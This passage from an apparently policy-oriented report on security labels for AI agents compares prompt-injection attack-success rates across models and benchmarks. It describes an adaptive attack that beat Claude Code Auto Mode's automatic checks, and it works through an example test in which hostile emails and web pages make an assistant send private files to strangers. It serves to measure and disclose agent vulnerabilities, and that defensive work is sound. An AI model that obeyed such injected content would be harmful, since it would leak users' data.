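An agent can resist every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one designed specifically for it. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto Mode, a setting that replaces permission prompts with automatic checks. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that setup, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts.

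The upper bound for the firm's test is about 0.4% if all 720 runs count as independent, or about 4% if repeating a scenario adds no information. Rehberger's result is far above both but doesn't contradict them, because the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was of a different kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

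### Which current results can be compared

The broadest recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of 22 models by the security company PromptArmor. It uses realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones the company's researchers have found in practice. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. All the models run at medium effort.

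The benchmark's rates for leading models, with 95% margins of error, are:

- Gemini 4 Carbon (Google): 2.4% ± 2.2
- Gemini 4 Argon (Google): 4.3% ± 2.9
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI): 7.6% ± 3.8
- Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic): 10.0% ± 4.2
- Grok 4.7 (xAI): 33.3% ± 6.7

The gap between Grok 4.7 and the others is much too large to be due to chance, at least on these tasks. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is well within the margins of error, so their order on the leaderboard means little. PromptArmor is an AI security company, so it has some reason to favour tests that produce alarming results. It describes its attacks as the most successful against frontier models from every provider.

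A note on the leaderboard also gives "k=5". That could mean an average over five runs or the chance of at least one success in five, and a label would have to specify which.

Buyers will be tempted to compare figures from different tests. Some comparisons are reasonable and others are not:

| Figures | Can a buyer compare them? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Grok 4.7 at 33.3%, both from PromptArmor | Yes, for the tasks in that benchmark |
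| Fable 5.2 at 10.0% from PromptArmor and Fable 5.1 at 0.1% from Gray Swan | No. The tasks, attacks and number of attempts all differ |
| Fable 5.1 at 9.26% and Opus 5 at 2.68% in the first coding test, both with thinking | Yes, but only for that attacker |
| Opus 5 at 2.0% and later at 4.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark, both at 15 attempts | No. The benchmark changed in between |

The third row needs its qualification because changing the attacker reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 did better against the first attacker. Against the stronger attacker, in the same 40 scenarios, attacks succeeded 90.93% of the time on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1.

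Most of these tests also measure a model in a test environment or in its maker's own product, so a seller that licensed the model couldn't simply copy its score onto a label.

### How quickly the numbers age

When Anthropic released Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and outside testers had to leave on the classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. A label using the first figure would have shown less than half the attack success rate of a label using the second.

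The change for Fable 5 was even larger. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes a rate of 0.41% for adaptive coding attacks from the June system card. The rate in the September card is 9.70%, over twenty times as high. The September test counted requests that were passed to Opus 4.8, which made up 99% of those that received a valid response. The use of Opus 4.8 can't fully explain the increase, since that model's rate was only 2.09% in June. Either the test changed in some other way, or passing a task to another model partway through makes attacks more likely to succeed.

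Claims of a record go out of date just as quickly. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Fable 5.1 had become Anthropic's most robust model on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, ten weeks after Fable 5.1's system card. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a separate section on prompt injection in the new model's system card.

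### A number, a band or a link

The best argument for printing a number is that buyers could compare products and sellers would compete to improve their scores. A number from a common test would also help companies in regulated sectors, which Anthropic says need standard tests to make informed decisions about risk.

However, sellers would have a reason to train for that test. If they know the attacks, they can teach the model to recognise them, which can lower the rate without making the model better at resisting new attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

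Fresh attacks make this harder but also make results from different dates less comparable, as happened with Opus 5. The operator could rerun the test on every product whenever the attacks change and publish the results together, but this would be expensive with hundreds of agents on the market.

Fresh attacks can also be unfair to particular products. Models that contestants attacked in Gray Swan's public competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. A label scheme couldn't do the same without exempting some sellers from the test.

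A band, such as "low", "medium" or "high", avoids false precision but keeps most of these problems. Suppose the limits between bands were 1% and 10%. Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards would be "low" on Gray Swan's benchmark at one attempt, "medium" in the first coding test and "high" in the second. Even with one agreed test, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's result from PromptArmor extends from 5.8% to 14.2%, so chance could decide whether it is rated "medium" or "high".

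A linked document can describe the whole design of the test, and the seller can update it. But few shoppers will follow a link to a document like the June system card, which runs to 319 pages. If the label gives only a link, a seller whose agent failed against most attacks also looks the same on the label as one whose agent resisted nearly all of them.

For now, the figures should stay on the technical sheet, in a fixed format, but the panel's description of the test should also state whether any attack succeeded. As a result, a shopper who reads only the panel will miss even a difference as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Reviewers can still publish such comparisons, and the panel's entries on access and enforcement show what a successful attack could do.

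A number could move to the panel once whole products are all tested on the same edition of a common test, with scenarios that sellers haven't seen. It should appear with its margin of error and date. Until then, sellers shouldn't be able to choose their own benchmark, because they would choose the one that gives them the lowest rate of successful attacks.

Reporting only that "some attacks succeeded" could also penalize a seller for testing thoroughly. A strong attacker with enough attempts will find a weakness in almost any current agent, while a seller that tries ten old attacks may truthfully report that none worked. The panel therefore has to show whether the attacker adapted, and the sheet has to give the number of scenarios and attempts.

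### The test result for the example assistant

Suppose the staff of the assistant's seller wrote 20 scenarios and made 50 attempts in each, revising the attack after every failure. Thirty of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, in six of the scenarios. The line on the panel could read:

"Our own staff attacked version 4.2 in November 2026, with email and browser access turned on. When an attack failed, they revised it and tried again. Some attacks made the agent send private files to a stranger. No one outside the company tested this version."

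The technical sheet would give the details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester | Seller's staff |
| Date and version | November 2026, version 4.2, model dated 14 November 2026 |
| Settings | As sold, with email, browser and project folder connected |
| Safeguards | The model's training; no filter and no limit on recipients |
| Scenarios | 20: ten hostile emails and ten hostile web pages |
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant send a private file to an outside address; success means the file arrived |
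| Attacker | People who knew how the product works and revised each failed attack |
| Attempts | 50 per scenario, 1,000 in all |
| Result | 30 attempts succeeded (3%), in 6 of 20 scenarios (30%) |
| Not tested | "Browse signed out"; tools and skills the user adds; attachments |

The sheet needs both percentages. A reader who saw only the 3% might think the assistant nearly safe, although an attacker who kept trying got through in almost a third of the scenarios. Applying the formula for independent attempts to the 3% would overstate the risk, because it predicts that the attacker would get through in about 16 of the 20 scenarios.

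If every attack had failed, the sheet should say "0 of 20 scenarios; for similar scenarios, the true share could be as high as 14%" rather than "0%" alone. This cautious upper bound is based on the 20 scenarios rather than the 1,000 attempts because repeated attempts in one scenario are not independent. To print a smaller figure, a seller would have to test more scenarios.

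## Checking the claims and keeping them current

The seller wrote every entry on the example assistant's panel and ran the only attack test supporting those entries. Buyers have little reason to believe such entries unless someone checks them. Website privacy seals and app-store privacy labels operated for years with little checking, and researchers have since measured how many were wrong.

### Seals on untrustworthy websites

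In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year, relying mainly on the sites' own accounts of their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked which of roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites were TRUSTe members. He took data on the sites' behavior from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each download on a virtual machine to look for spyware.

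Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Anyone who knew these figures should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. The pattern persisted after Edelman allowed for each site's traffic and type. Edelman argues that untrustworthy sites sought the seal disproportionately and that TRUSTe did little to stop them.

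Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's tests covered things that TRUSTe's rules did not, such as how many emails a site sent. Some of the failing sites may therefore have followed all of TRUSTe's rules. But visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of general good conduct, much as a buyer might take "sandboxed" to mean that email is safe.

A rival seal programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) failed. Three failures are too few to establish that its seal was better than none. The detailed checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in all, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

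TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants never earned a certificate and that every certified site had to change something before being certified. But strict entry requirements do little about what a site does afterwards. Edelman found reports of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe had received since January 2003 led it to require any change. The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of the total.

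### App labels compared with what the apps send

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and Google's equivalent, the Data Safety section, became mandatory in July 2022. Developers fill in both themselves. To check them, researchers run an app automatically, record the data it reads or sends, and compare the results with the label.

*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for iPhone apps, and *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) did it for Android apps. The most recent audit, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset.

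| Audit | Apps tested | Apps with at least one problem | Why the figure needs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, iPhone | 5,102 | 3,423 (67%) | The sample favoured apps that already looked suspicious |
| Arkalakis and colleagues, Android | Almost 5,000 | 81% | It includes data that an app read but may never have sent |
| Xiong and colleagues, Vision Pro | 324 | 188 (58%) | It also counts errors in privacy policies and in a technical file for Apple |

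None of these figures measures only labeling errors. Google's rules define "collected" data as data that leaves the device, so an app that reads the user's location but doesn't send it anywhere need not declare it. Arkalakis and colleagues used network traffic to check the disclosure of data shared with others, and found it incomplete in 43.1% of apps. That figure is a better guide, although Google also exempts some sharing, for example with companies that process data for the developer.

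Even so, many labels were wrong. Xiong and colleagues counted 1,785 errors in the labels alone, and in 658 of them the app collected data that its label listed as not collected. Their tool seems fairly dependable at finding problems, since it caught 151 of the 157 that people had found by hand in 50 apps.

Much of this inaccuracy probably came from ignorance rather than deceit. Developers build apps with other companies' code, for advertising or counting users, and may not know what data it sends. Xiao and colleagues read 18 guides that makers of such code had written on how to fill in Apple's label, and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. On Android, though, Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the app's own code in 41% of cases. Agent sellers similarly rely on other companies' models and tools, so an honest seller may also make false statements about its agent.

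Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies, four of which disputed how the researchers had classified the data. Vague categories caused some of these disputes. One developer argued that a token used to credit advertisements was not a device identifier. An agent label with narrow questions should lead to fewer such disputes.

A cheaper kind of audit compares documents. Both *PrivPRISM* (2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) compare Google's labels with the developers' privacy policies. This method can cover many apps, but it can't show which document is wrong when they differ, or whether either is true when they match. *PrivPRISM* cites a study of more than 100,000 apps sold in both Apple's and Google's stores, which found that 60% of the apps declared different practices to the two companies.

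### Four ways to check a claim

| Method | Cost and speed | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Almost free; same day | Blank or contradictory entries | False statements, and anything the seller doesn't know |
| Document review | An assessor's time; days or weeks | Missing procedures, and settings that contradict the label | Controls that exist on paper but are off |
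| Laboratory testing | The most expensive per product; usually weeks | Limits that fail, actions missing from the log, weak resistance to attack | Later changes, and most of what happens on the seller's servers |
| Continuous monitoring | Expensive to set up, then cheap per check | New tools, changed defaults, sudden changes in behaviour | Anything its fixed tests don't cover |

Prices for checking agents are hard to find, but related schemes give some idea. Singapore charges about 40 times as much to apply for its top level, where a laboratory tries to break into the product, as for its lowest. Automated testing can be far quicker than an audit, and Xiong and colleagues needed only 20 minutes per app once they had built their equipment. A quick test still has to operate the product. In their trial, 50 apps made 1,276 distinct network requests when the tool operated them and 405 when left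 idle.

The right method depends on the claim. Self-declaration is enough for the support period and the vulnerability contact, because anyone can see whether updates arrive and whether the contact form works. Claims about data retention and past incidents need a document review by someone with access to the seller's internal records. A laboratory should test what the agent can access, what it logs, what it can undo, which limits hold and how well it resists attack. In the attack tests, testers should adapt their methods to the agent's responses. Monitoring suits the model, the tools and the default settings, because the seller can change them overnight.

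Not every product needs every method. A scheme could collect declarations from all sellers and monitor all products automatically, but test in the laboratory only the products with the widest access, those that draw credible complaints, and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the seller of a product with limited access would know that nobody was likely to test it.

### What existing certificates cover

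Sellers of agents already show buyers several certificates and audit reports, and none of them checks everything on the panel.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company's general controls over its service | Risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | Whether any particular product is secure |
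| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | The provider's answers to a standard questionnaire; a higher level adds ISO/IEC 42001 | Attack tests on a particular agent |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's safeguards, including attack tests | Agents, tools and settings outside the scope the seller chose |

A SOC 2 report is also only as reliable as its auditor. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the compliance company Delve of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (*Delve*, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group says 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Inc. reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarity to standard templates. Whoever is right, a customer who saw only the words "SOC 2 compliant" could not have noticed the similarity.

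Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's management system. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that the service does not certify any product, application or output. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the certifying bodies. It may improve weak auditing, but it doesn't extend certification to products.

The same terms contain a rule that an agent label could copy. A certified company must tell UL Solutions before it deploys any change that could affect whether it still meets the requirements, including a change of model or major supplier. If it doesn't, the certificate is no longer valid. Certificates typically last three years, with at least one follow-up check a year.

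AIUC-1 comes closest to what an agent label needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification takes most companies four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the seller close them, and then attack the agent with prompt injections and other threats. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor must read production code, settings and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts.

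Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. The consultant's assistant might earn a certificate with its mail tool switched off. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results. A label could cite an AIUC-1 test if it named the version, tools and settings tested.

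### Records that a machine can check

A certificate describes a product on the day of the audit, but engineers are also working on records that show what an agent ran on a particular occasion. The best-known proposal is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), which the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over governance of TRACE in August.

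The agent's software runs in a protected part of a server's processor. The processor computes a hash of that software and signs it with a key built into the chip, which the chip's maker can vouch for. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) adds this proof to a signed record with the following contents:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights;
- a hash of the policy in force, and whether the software enforced it;
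- the number of tool calls, and a hash of their transcript;
- a link to a public registry that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

Anyone checking the record compares these hashes with the ones the seller published. The seller can keep the transcript private and produce it if a dispute arises. The hash will then show whether anyone has edited the transcript since it was hashed.

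This deals with a weakness in document review. OPAQUE argues that a written policy or sandbox setting doesn't prove which controls stayed in force while an agent ran, according to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026). The argument is sound, although OPAQUE has an interest in it because it sells this kind of protected computing.

A valid TRACE record can still describe an unsafe agent. If the assistant's policy allows it to email anyone, the record will prove that this policy was in force. The specification is a developer preview and may change. It supports server hardware, and the assistant's scaffold runs on a laptop, so TRACE could cover the model on the seller's servers but not the mail tool. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated systems often download the same package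 many times.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. A signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the signer recorded everything. For that reason, the draft also lets the records form part of the kind of evidence that TRACE uses.

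### Changes that should reopen a label

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a "substantial modification" makes a product legally new, so the seller's obligations start again. Ordinary software updates usually don't count. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's final guidance, even a security update can count if it changes the product's intended purpose beyond what the seller foresaw, or adds risks missing from the original risk assessment. Examples include an update that materially alters data flows or opens a new external interface.

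The legal threshold for a substantial change is too high for a label. It depends on what the seller foresaw, so a seller that lists every likely change in its first risk assessment may never cross it. A change can also matter to buyers without being substantial in the legal sense.

| Event | What the seller changes on the label | Deadline | Substantial modification under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
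| New model | Model date; attack tests become "not tested with this model" | Same day | Probably not, unless it adds risks the seller had not foreseen |
| New tool | Access, content from strangers, limits | Before release | Quite possibly, if data can now go somewhere new |
| Looser default setting | Every entry the setting affects | Before release | Only if it adds an unforeseen risk or purpose |
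| Exploited flaw | Affected claim becomes "under review", without technical details; a dated incident follows once the seller has fixed it | 72 hours after confirmation | The flaw is not a modification, and the fix usually isn't either |

After a substantial modification, the seller has to reconsider whether the support period is still long enough, though the period doesn't automatically restart or extend. The label should show the result, since support "until December 2031" may have been enough when the product was an email assistant but may be too short once it runs a company's payments.

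Other companies can also modify a product, as when a reseller adds a payment tool to the assistant and sells the result. If the addition is a substantial modification, the reseller may take on a manufacturer's duties, but only for the modified part if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product. A payment tool that hostile emails can trigger probably would affect the whole product. In either case, the reseller's version should have its own label, because the original seller's tests didn't cover it.

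### A silent model change

On 12 January 2027 the seller of the consultant's assistant replaces the model on its servers. The scaffold on the laptop stays at version 4.2, so the consultant sees no update. The panel still lists a model dated 14 November and a test from that month in which attacks succeeded in 6 of 20 scenarios.

Self-declaration works only if whoever maintains the label hears that the model has changed. A document review or laboratory test from November doesn't help, because it examined the old model. If the seller held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from UL Solutions, it might have had to report the change to UL Solutions in advance, but not to the consultant.

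Monitoring has a better chance of detecting a model swap. Suppose the scheme's operator sends the same 100 hostile emails each week to an ordinary account that the seller can't recognise. About three usually succeed, but this week twelve do. The operator can't tell from this what changed, but it has good reason to ask the seller. If the seller's servers produced TRACE records, the hash of the model's weights would change with the first request after the swap. The consultant can't compute that hash, so recognising the change depends on the seller having published the old one.

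Under the deadlines above, the seller would have changed the heading on 12 January to give the new model's date, and the test entry to read "not tested with this model". The seller's staff then write 20 new scenarios, and attacks succeed in 11. Two equally resistant models would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between this result and the old model's about one time in five, so the result doesn't establish that the new model is worse. The label should still include it, with the usual margin of error, because it is the only result for the model customers now use.

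Only the claims that depend on the model's behaviour need a new test, so most of the panel stays valid. A seller that enforces more of its limits in code will therefore spend less on retesting, which is a useful incentive to enforce them that way.

If the label reads "Supplier may change the model without notice", the seller may not know when the model changes, so the operator should rely more on monitoring.

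### Expiry, correction and penalties

The following terms would suit an agent label:

- The seller confirms every entry at least once a year, or the label expires.
- An attack test expires after six months, or immediately if the model changes.
- A public registry shows the current label, its status and every earlier version with dates.
- Anyone can submit evidence that an entry is false. The seller has 14 days to correct or contest it, or three days if the entry says the agent "cannot" do something.
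- If the seller misses the deadline, the operator suspends the label and publishes the reason.
- A seller suspended twice in two years loses the label for a year.

The exact periods are debatable. Six months is long for products whose makers may release new models every few months, but a shorter limit could make testing too expensive for small developers.

Automatic suspension matters more than the length of the deadline, because few developers answer requests that carry no consequences. Xiong and colleagues heard from under a tenth of the developers they contacted, and Staufer and colleagues also received few substantive comments. The operator should also have to publish how many complaints it receives and what it does about them, which Edelman suggested regulators could require of certifiers.

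Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a false claim earns a seller *G*, and the operator detects it with probability *p*, a penalty *F* deters the seller on purely financial grounds only when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a seller makes an extra $200,000 in profit by falsely claiming that its agent "cannot email strangers", and the scheme's operator catches one in five such claims. Any penalty below $1 million leaves the seller better off on average. Random testing raises the chance of catching a false claim, so smaller fines can be enough to deter sellers.

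TRUSTe's settlement would have failed this test. The company paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. Consumer groups called the sum far too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of the money TRUSTe had received for those reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. But if a company has to give back only a portion, skipping the work can pay even when it is certain to be caught. The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015 (FTC, 2015), also bans TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, and the bad publicity presumably harmed it too.

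A private scheme can't fine anyone without a contract. It could require each seller to pay a deposit, which the scheme would keep if a claim proved deliberately false. Larger penalties would have to come from new legislation or existing law on deceptive claims.

### When the seller pays the assessor

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Most certifiers work this way, and the seller can usually choose which one to hire. A certifier known to be strict may therefore lose business to a more lenient one.

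AIUC combines more roles than most. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps sellers meet it, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. That is a fair point, but the strength of this incentive depends on what the policies cover. If a policy excludes the consultant's stolen invoice, or the consultant never discovers the theft, AIUC pays nothing.

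Sellers will probably have to keep paying for tests, since few buyers could afford them, but the operator can stop sellers from choosing who does the testing. Sellers would pay a standard fee to the scheme, which would randomly assign an approved laboratory that had not helped to prepare the product. The operator would then retest a sample of the products each laboratory had passed and publish how often the results differed. A laboratory that kept missing obvious failures would lose its approval, and anyone could look up which labels relied on its work.

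## Do security labels change what consumers buy?

Even an accurate, well-checked label does little for shoppers who ignore it. Researchers have studied how people respond to security labels on smart speakers, cameras and other connected devices, but apparently not yet on agents. In nearly all of these studies, people preferred the more secure product when a label identified it. But few of the studies involved a real purchase, and those are the hardest to interpret.

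### What people say they want

Cranor and co-authors (2019) interviewed 24 people who had bought connected devices. Most had not considered privacy or security before buying, yet when the interviewers asked them to rank what mattered in such a purchase, they put both just behind features and price. A lack of labels may explain part of this gap, because the few who had looked for security information found it difficult or impossible to get.

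In *Toward Transparent IoT Purchases*, Kqiku and Reinhardt (2026) asked 565 people in Germany to each rate about half of 57 privacy and security properties from 1 to 5. Alerts about errors or suspicious events had the highest average rating at 4.38, followed by encrypted passwords and encrypted connections at 4.35 each. Help with informing guests about data protection had the lowest at 2.76.

Participants often described secure default settings and updates as a minimum standard. They treated other properties, such as the country that stores their data, as choices. Kqiku and Reinhardt suggest showing the minimum standards as pass or fail and displaying the other properties more prominently. However, participants gave up nothing when they rated these properties. People who regard updates as a minimum may also assume that every product has them and never check.

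The Carnegie Mellon follow-up study tested individual label entries on 1,371 Americans. Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked each person to imagine buying a smart speaker or light bulb whose label gave a single fact, and repeated this with three different facts. The table shows how much each fact changed the odds that people saw more risk or became more willing to buy, compared with a label stating that the device collects data only to function. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

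| Fact on the label | Odds of seeing more risk | Odds of being more willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Maker sells data to third parties | Multiplied by 27 | Divided by 24 |
| No security updates | Multiplied by 9.6 | Divided by 8.4 |
| Automatic security updates | Divided by 9.9 | Multiplied by 4.3 |
| Internal and external security audits | Divided by 2.7 | Multiplied by 1.6 |
| Maker fixes flaws within a month, on average | Multiplied by 3.1 | Divided by 3.0 |

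The last row seems to have reminded people that the device would have flaws. The researchers had expected it to reassure them, because industry guidance treats a month as a reasonable time to fix a severe flaw. An honest entry on an agent's label, such as "two incidents since launch, both fixed", could put buyers off in the same way.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues expect that their method exaggerates these effects, because the entries on a full label compete for attention.

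In *IoT labels’ impact on security and privacy concerns*, Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb studied whether people care who checks a label. They showed 179 Americans a picture of a packaged smart speaker, with or without a government-backed label, and described how makers earned the label. People who saw the label were less concerned about security and privacy, but the researchers found no difference between labels based on the maker's own declaration and labels based on an outside audit. With only about 26 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. If there is no difference, buyers will trust an unchecked label as readily as a checked one, so the scheme's operator can't rely on them to be sceptical.

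### Choosing between imaginary products

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in price, features and label, so they have to make trade-offs. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much price, features and label each matter to them.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues recruited 3,000 British adults for *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (2020) and kept 2,918 after attention checks. Each participant made ten choices for each of two types of device, drawn from security cameras, smart TVs, thermostats and wearables. Each choice was between three versions of the device and buying none. Each participant saw only one of seven labels, which appeared on some versions but not others.

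| What the device had | Odds of choosing it, compared with a device without it |
|---|---|
| Premium features | 11.8 times |
| Fact label: long support, no data sharing, security icon | 5.5 times |
| The same label without the icon | 5.2 times |
| Grade A, on a scale from A to G | 3.6 times |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 times |
| Grade D | 2.2 times |
| Fact label: short support, shares data | 2.1 times |
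| Grade G | 0.8 times |

These are averages over the four devices. Doubling the odds raises a device's chance of being chosen from one in three to one in two, so a label showing short support and data sharing made a device considerably more popular than no label. Participants shown that label never saw a better one, so they may have taken the presence of a label as a good sign.

The estimated premiums are also suspiciously high. People seemed willing to pay £48 more for premium features on a camera whose basic version cost £100, and about another £48 for the better fact labels. Johnson and colleagues got these estimates even after warning participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay.

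*Stay Smart* (2022), by BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, describes a similar trial with 5,943 adults. The trial compared a graded label of one to four shields with two labels that gave the date when guaranteed security updates would end, one in plain text and one with an icon. Participants were 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device if it had any of the labels, and the graded shield had the largest effect. They would apparently have paid an extra A$322 to A$377 for a labelled television, when prices ranged from A$1,000 to A$1,800.

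Some of the "guaranteed until" dates had already passed by the time of the trial. The plain-text label with an expired date had no effect on choices, but the version with an icon still made participants 4 points more likely to choose a device. Some participants were evidently responding to the icon instead of the date.

About half of those who saw the graded shield thought one shield meant poor security, although it meant the device met a baseline. More than half thought a device with four shields was four times as secure as a device with one. The date labels were clearer on the whole, but a third of participants thought the date marked the end of an extended warranty.

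Fact labels did better than grades in Britain and worse in Australia, but these results may not conflict, because the fact labels differed. The British one covered three subjects, while the Australian ones gave only a date. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* that preferences can also change with use. Their 500 participants at first expected the labels with more information to be the most helpful, but moved towards simpler designs once they had to compare products. This supports a short panel with the details one click away, and suggests that asking people which label they like is a poor way to design one.

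Researchers also disagree about wording. *Nudging purchase intention towards more secure domestic IoT* (Walterscheid, Huijts and van Sintemaartensdijk, 2024) tested labels on 193 Dutch students and 278 people in the UK. In both groups, positive wording and a higher security level increased intention to buy, and the security level mattered more to people who trusted the label. *Investigating the effect of security and privacy on IoT device purchase behaviour* (Delft University of Technology) likewise found that describing gains steered people towards secure devices better than describing losses. Other researchers recommend stating what could go wrong without a protection, because people react more strongly to losses.

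The wording of an agent label should depend on the label's purpose. Positive wording can make people more eager to buy any product, including a badly contained one. The consultant needs to know that a hostile email could make the assistant send files to a stranger, even if disclosing this reduces sales.

### Putting money at stake

People can overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to avoid this by making each answer matter to the participant. They told participants about a chance to earn a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Participants then filled in tables like the one below, where the first two columns are the options. The last two columns show the extra cost of updates and the best choices for someone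 who values automatic updates at $12.

| Coupon, no security updates | Coupon, automatic security updates | Extra cost of updates | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $35 | $0 | Updates |
| $35 | $30 | $5 | Updates |
| $35 | $25 | $10 | Updates |
| $35 | $20 | $15 | No updates |
| $35 | $15 | $20 | No updates |
| $35 | $10 | $25 | No updates |

In the fifth row, the $35 coupon lowers the price of the device without updates to $25, and the $15 coupon lowers the price of the device with updates to $45, so anyone who takes the $15 coupon is paying $20 for updates. The row where a person switches from one column to the other shows roughly what updates are worth to them. The person in the table switches between $10 and $15.

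The researchers told participants that they would pick one row at random and honour the choice made in it, which gives people a reason to answer truthfully. If the person who values updates at $12 exaggerates by choosing them in the fourth row, and that row is picked, they pay $15 for something worth $12 to them. If they understate by refusing updates in the third row, and that row is picked, they save $10 but lose updates worth $12 to them.

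The first phase had 130 participants. In the statistical model, the premium for automatic updates over none was about $12, a fifth of the device's price. It was about $4 higher for people who could correctly explain what the options meant. Cloud storage that did not identify the user had a similar premium over storage that did.

In the second phase, 50 other people compared three complete labels for the same speaker. They would pay about $38 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective label. They would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no security information than for the one with the least protective label. Fifteen of the 50 said they would assume an unlabelled speaker was like others on the market.

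This result contradicts the British finding that an unflattering fact label was better than none, probably because these participants had seen all three labels and knew what a good one looked like. Real shoppers would also see good labels on some products, so the result supports the earlier argument that a voluntary label gives sellers a reason to hide information.

The dollar amounts are less trustworthy than the method suggests. Participants believed that real money was involved, but the speaker and smoke detector did not exist, so nobody bought anything. Each participant received a flat $10 bonus after the researchers explained the deception. Participants were also unusually interested and well informed. Of the 737 people who completed the first phase's screening questions, only 130 were included in the analysis, and the second phase kept only those who understood every term on the labels.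 Security was the only difference between the two products in each table, which made it hard to overlook.

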